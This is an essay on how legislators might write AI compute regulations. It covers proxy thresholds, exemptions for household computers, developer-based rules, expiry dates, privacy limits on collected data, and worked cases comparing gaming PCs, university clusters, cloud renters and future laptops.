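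### Stand-ins for the danger

Legislators want to prevent a catastrophe, but they have to regulate something measurable, such as a chip's speed. The Institute for Law & AI's *The governance misspecification problem* covers cases where such a stand-in stops matching the purpose of the law. A speed limit, for example, is a stand-in for safe driving. It works well enough because drivers and police can both measure speed, even though some fast driving is safe and some slow driving isn't.

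Legal proxies tend to fail sooner when the technology is new. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, with a definition so loose that it covered any new car with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write another. Section 1201, the ban on tools for breaking digital locks, had a similar problem. One of its architects told Congress that it was "drafted carefully to target 'black boxes'", meaning physical devices for pirates. Pirates used software instead, and the ban ended up applying to published code.

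An AI rule probably has to rely on some stand-in for danger. A legislature could instead regulate any model that is in fact dangerous, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that this would give developers a reason not to look for dangers in their own models. Researchers also disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. The drafter's job is therefore to choose a stand-in that fails slowly and does little damage when it fails.

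### A hurried first draft

Suppose a legislature wants early warning of any training run that might produce a model able to help someone kill thousands of people. A hurried drafter might write:

> Anyone who owns computing equipment capable of more than 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second must register it and report every AI model trained on it.

The limit equals about five H100s. The table applies the draft to four cases, using 16-bit operations:

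| Case | Operations per second | Result under the draft | Sensible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming PC with one RTX 5090 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | Exempt | Exempt |
| University cluster of 64 H100s | 6.3 × 10¹⁶ | Register and report | Exempt |
| Cloud customer renting 1,000 H100s | 9.9 × 10¹⁷ | Exempt, because the customer owns nothing | Depends on the job |
| 2032 laptop as fast as a server with eight H100s | 7.9 × 10¹⁵ | Register and report | Exempt, unless dangerous training has become possible on it |

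The draft gets only the gaming PC right. The university would have to register even if it used its cluster for climate research. It would also have to report every small model its students trained.

The laptop is a deliberately hard case. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander estimates that the price of a given level of chip performance falls by 30% a year. At that rate, $320,000 worth of H100s would still cost about $38,000 in 2032, far more than a laptop. But the older export limits on fast computers did come to cover ordinary machines as hardware improved, so a drafter should plan for that.

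### Exempting home computers and small jobs

An explicit exemption for ordinary computing prevents the most obvious collateral restriction, and regulators currently give up very little by including one. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-center AI chips were less than 1% of all high-end chips made in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

However, a badly worded exemption can make a law ineffective. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 added a royalty to the price of equipment that made digital copies of music. Its definition of a digital music recording left out anything stored on an object that also held computer programs, such as a hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the Ninth Circuit ruled that the device was outside the act because it copied its music from a computer. Home computers stayed exempt, but the court accepted that its reading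 would "effectively eviscerate the Act", since any manufacturer could avoid the law by routing music through a hard drive.

Exemptions based on how a manufacturer markets a chip, like those in the existing chip rules, can be exploited in the same way. About 4,000 RTX 5090 gaming cards in a warehouse could perform 10²⁵ operations in a year, if someone managed to make them work together, and under such an exemption their owner would have nothing to report. An exemption for computers that people keep for household use would cover a gamer's PC but not the warehouse.

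The loss of safety under either version grows over time. Sastry and colleagues admit that training on many linked gaming cards is possible in principle, and that a determined group might accept the slower speed.

### Combining thresholds

A rule with several thresholds can apply to projects that exceed all of them or any one of them. If a law covers runs that use more than 10²⁵ operations *and* cost more than $10 million, small developers are exempt if they stay under either threshold. With *or*, the law would also cover runs that exceed only one threshold, so regulators would be less likely to miss a dangerous run.

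With H100s at $3 an hour and 40% efficiency, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $21 million today. If rental prices fell by 30% a year, the same run would cost less than $10 million in a little over two years, and about $3.5 million in five. If the law covered only runs that met both a computing threshold and a $10 million cost threshold, it would stop covering this run once the cost fell below $10 million. Cheaper computing would then not bring more and more small developers under the law, but the run would be just as dangerous as before.

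Nobody knows where limits on computing should be set. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, only four of which set such limits. Their thresholds for prohibiting training outright range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. Their thresholds for requiring a cluster to be monitored or licensed range from 16 H100s to about 1,000. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defends its low limits by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and that setting the limits too high would be far worse than setting them too low.

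Even "training compute" is hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include failed runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data. They also ask about models that keep learning while people use them. If all of that use counted as training, the total for a popular model could grow without limit. If such a model had open weights, a careless definition could classify people who merely run it at home as developers.

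Whoever can change the threshold largely controls how far the rule spreads. *The governance misspecification problem* recommends letting agencies update technical thresholds quickly, which would keep the rule accurate but give agencies the power that critics fear. The law could instead let the agency raise the threshold but leave any reduction to the legislature. This would prevent the agency from quietly expanding the rule, but the threshold could stay too high for years while algorithms improve. One compromise would let the agency lower the threshold for a few months in an emergency, after publishing its evidence.

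### Covering companies instead of machines

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the rule on the developer. Their sample wording covers any person or company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing broadly capable AI. They compare this to banking, where regulators supervise the whole bank because its products change too fast to approve one at a time. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House science office, and it does not represent the government's position.

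Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming. Training it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 1047, so a rule that covered only models above that threshold would have missed it, while a rule for large companies would have covered OpenAI and everything it made. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators could spare ordinary users mainly because progress depended on enormous training runs, which only big companies could afford. If progress came to depend less on such runs, training thresholds would miss more of the danger, but regulators could still see a company's total spending.

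A spending threshold protects owners of ordinary computers better than the other designs do, because it doesn't depend on how fast their machines are. A hobbyist with a 2032 laptop would still spend far less than $1 billion. Spending is also a better test than the revenue figure in California's and New York's laws, since a startup can spend billions of investors' money before it sells anything.

Companies could try to split their spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labor law already have tests for when to treat related companies as one. A small group with a dangerous model is a more serious problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would miss such a group and that they "do not have any very good answer". Covering a company also achieves little if its duties are weak. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for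 Responsible Innovation, no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and the three leading developers have each weakened or worked around their own commitments.

### Punishing conduct instead of limiting capacity

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that laws should apply to particular uses of AI and their effects. A general-purpose model can write children's stories or screen job applicants, and these raise different problems. The model's uses share only technical facts, such as its size, which are a poor guide to any particular harm. They would have laws rely on such technical stand-ins sparingly.

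A law against using AI for fraud doesn't restrict anyone's computer, so this kind of law appeals to people who want to protect general-purpose computing. But it can still spread to ordinary computing if its wording is broad. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization". Read literally, this covers someone who shares a password with a partner or checks social media at work against company policy. Before courts narrowed the law, prosecutors charged several people for breaking a website's terms of service or an employer's rules.

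Rules on use can also create more paperwork than rules on developers, because far more people use AI than build it. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments when AI affected decisions about jobs, loans or housing. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed both, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

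Following the third guardrail, legislatures could use laws on conduct to deal with most harms, including fraud and deepfakes, and limit computing only to prevent disasters whose damages no one could pay. Regulators would lose an early chance to prevent the lesser harms, but legislatures would find it harder to justify a chip rule by pointing to an unpleasant use of AI.

### Expiry dates and reviews

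If a rule has an expiry date, its supporters must win a new vote to keep it, instead of its opponents having to win one to repeal it. Requiring a review is a weaker safeguard than an expiry date because officials can conclude that their own rule is working. According to *The governance misspecification problem*, American agencies often treat required reviews as a formality, though reviews work better in some other countries.

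In a useful review, officials would examine a sample of models from just above and just below the threshold to check whether those above it are really more dangerous. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly argues for oversight that can detect when its own measurements are failing. Replacing each failing test with a new one doesn't solve the problem, because any measure becomes less reliable once companies start working to score well on it.

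An AI rule should expire unless the agency has published what it collected, whom the rule affected and what danger it prevented. The Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, shows why an expiry date alone isn't enough. Section 215, which let the government demand business records, was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress renewed it several times, while the National Security Agency secretly used it to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. The expiry dates did little because most people didn't know how the government was using the section. Edward Snowden revealed the program in 2013, and when the section next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection.

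The drawback is that a deadlocked legislature could let a necessary rule lapse. Some drafters plan from the start for their rules to be replaced. Ball has separately proposed a system of licensed private regulators, which *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes as a transitional arrangement, to be replaced once people know more about the risks.

### Checks that answer only yes or no

Inspectors don't need to see a company's data to know whether it kept to a limit. Sastry and colleagues hope for technology that would give inspectors only a yes or no. For example, a sealed device could count the operations in a training run, compare the total with the limit and send only the answer. Arms inspectors have developed similar "information barriers", which confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing its design.

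This would prevent the kind of surveillance that critics expect from Plan A, but it isn't ready. The draft treaty begins with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips, in the hope that tamper-resistant features will later allow fewer inspections. Current laws are much less intrusive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the American, European and British systems all relied on companies' own figures, without an independent technical check. Relying on those figures protects privacy but makes it easy for companies to lie.

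Yes-or-no checks can also miss dangers. An inspector who learns only that a run stayed below the limit can't tell that the company was training a model to design poisons. The choice of question matters as much as the size of the answer, since "Did this run exceed 10²⁵ operations?" and "Did this computer run a banned program?" both take one bit to answer. If officials could change the question with a software update, the device could become the program-blocker that Doctorow warned about, so the law should specify the question and not let officials change it.

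A simpler version is possible now for rented computing. Sastry and colleagues would identify only customers who directly buy very large amounts of computing, using records cloud companies already keep, such as chip hours and how the chips are connected. Someone who rents one chip for an evening would remain anonymous to the government.

### Courts, publication and limits on data

In August 2026, ARI (2026) complained that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Without published criteria, developers can't tell whether a planned release will be blocked, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are gradually blocking smaller models. Published decisions would make such an expansion visible early. Officials could withhold technical details that might help an attacker, but they should have to name the legal test and explain how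 the model failed it.

Court review slows officials down and gives them less freedom in an emergency. A law can deal with this by letting them act first and requiring a hearing within days. Appeals also matter when the regulator is not a government agency. The administration has been considering an industry body that would write and enforce rules for AI developers. Lawfare describes a version in which a company could appeal first to a supervising agency and then to a federal court.

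A ban on secondary use lets officials use information only for the purpose for which they collected it. It would stop the police from searching a register of AI chips for evidence of copyright infringement. It could also stop them from using the register to find a terrorist, so legislators would have to decide in advance whether to allow exceptions, each of which would make the next easier to justify.

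A ban on using collected data for other purposes can fail when people most need it. American law kept census answers confidential before the Second World War, but Congress suspended that protection in 1942. In 1943, the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Because an agency cannot hand over information it never collected, a drafter should first reduce data collection and treat the ban as a backup.

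### Safeguards that a government can't drop on their own

The census case illustrates critics' concern about Plan A, that governments could keep the monitoring and drop the privacy rules. No ordinary law can fully prevent this, because one legislature can't stop the next from changing the law. But a drafter can tie the two parts together with an inseverability clause, which directs courts to end the monitoring too if they strike down the privacy rules. Without such a clause, courts that strike down one part of a law usually try to save the rest. A later legislature could repeal the clause, but it would have to do so openly.

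Governments can also disable a safeguard without repealing it. In January 2025, President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism surveillance. This left the board with too few members to make formal decisions, but the surveillance continued. A stronger AI law would suspend the agency's power to collect reports whenever the watchdog could not operate.

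Opponents of the control could then end the monitoring by blocking appointments to the watchdog or by suing over a minor safeguard. A grace period of a few months would reduce this risk but not remove it. The only safeguard that doesn't depend on later politicians is to build hardware that lacks the power in question. A future government can't remotely switch off chips that were made without a remote off switch, though it could require one in new chips.

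### The repaired clause

A second draft might combine most of these choices:

A rule could require anyone who trains an AI model with more than 10²⁵ operations, at a computing cost of more than $10 million, to report the run to a regulator before using or releasing the model. Companies under common control would count as one. Nothing in the act would require anyone to register, alter or open to inspection a computer kept for household use. The regulator could raise the reporting limits, but could lower them only in an emergency, for up to 180 days and after publishing its evidence. Only the legislature could lower them for longer. The regulator could use a report only to judge the danger of the model it describes, and would have to publish its reasons for any decision. The developer could appeal to a court. The act would expire after four years, and the reporting requirement would end sooner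 if the legislature or a court removed the household exemption or the provisions on the use of reports, published reasons and appeals.

| Case | Time needed for 10²⁵ operations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming PC | 4,000 years | Exempt |
| University cluster | 12 years | Exempt |
| Cloud customer with 1,000 H100s | About 9 months, for $21 million | Must report if it trains one model for that long |
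| 2032 laptop | About 100 years | Exempt |

The new clause treats the university sensibly and distinguishes between two kinds of cloud customer. A studio that rents 1,000 chips for a weekend to render a film doesn't have to report anything, but a company that spends nine months training a large model must report the training. The company can't avoid this by dividing the work among its subsidiaries.

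The clause still does not cover a customer who uses the 1,000 chips to run a dangerous model that somebody else trained. Existing rules have the same gap. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that current training thresholds impose no duties on running a model, and treats the thresholds as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look. A drafter could close the gap by covering large-scale use in data centers. But extending the rule to everyone who runs a powerful model would bring in home users, because their computers can already run models.

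Exempting the laptop is right only if the danger still begins at 10²⁵ operations. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, by 2032 the same ability would take about 1.4 × 10²² operations, which the laptop could do in about 50 days. Its owner could then train a model as capable as those the act was written to cover, without having to tell anyone. No change to the wording can fix this without covering the laptop or giving up the purpose of the act.

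### When home computers catch up

A government in that position could accept the risk. Few people explicitly recommend this, but Doctorow comes close, since he expects some programs to frighten him and still opposes locking down computers to stop them. The case for accepting the risk is strongest if home-trained models are only slightly more dangerous than the information already online. If one person could start a pandemic with such a model, hardly anyone would accept the risk to keep computers unrestricted.

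Another option is to defend against misuse, which both Sastry and colleagues and Ball and Ramakrishnan favor. Sastry and colleagues expect that exempt hardware will eventually be capable of risky work, so they want society to use the larger, regulated computers to build defenses first. Ball and Ramakrishnan call for "massive societal investment" in protecting critical infrastructure, partly using the most advanced models. They think strict limits on possessing models would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. Defense doesn't require restricting home computers, but it has to be ready in time. Software companies can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but a new vaccine takes months to produce and distribute.

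The remaining option is to keep the exemption until the danger arrives and then require a new law. This is roughly the position of Alexander, who points out that Plan A's limits on consumer hardware could wait until people see whether they are needed. MIRI's drafters would rather restrict research now to prevent the danger from arising.

Requiring a new law fits best with the rest of the clause, because it would force legislators to debate limits on home computers openly instead of leaving them to an agency. It also works well alongside defense. Its weakness is that a legislature might wait for a disaster and then write a harsher law than it would have written calmly. By then, people might have copied the dangerous models so widely that a law about hardware would do little good.

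A yearly public estimate of the smallest set of computers able to train a dangerous model would help. If methods improve three- to tenfold a year, then in two to four years one gaming PC will be able to do a job that now takes 100. That may be long enough to build some defenses and hold a proper debate, but a sudden breakthrough could leave no warning.
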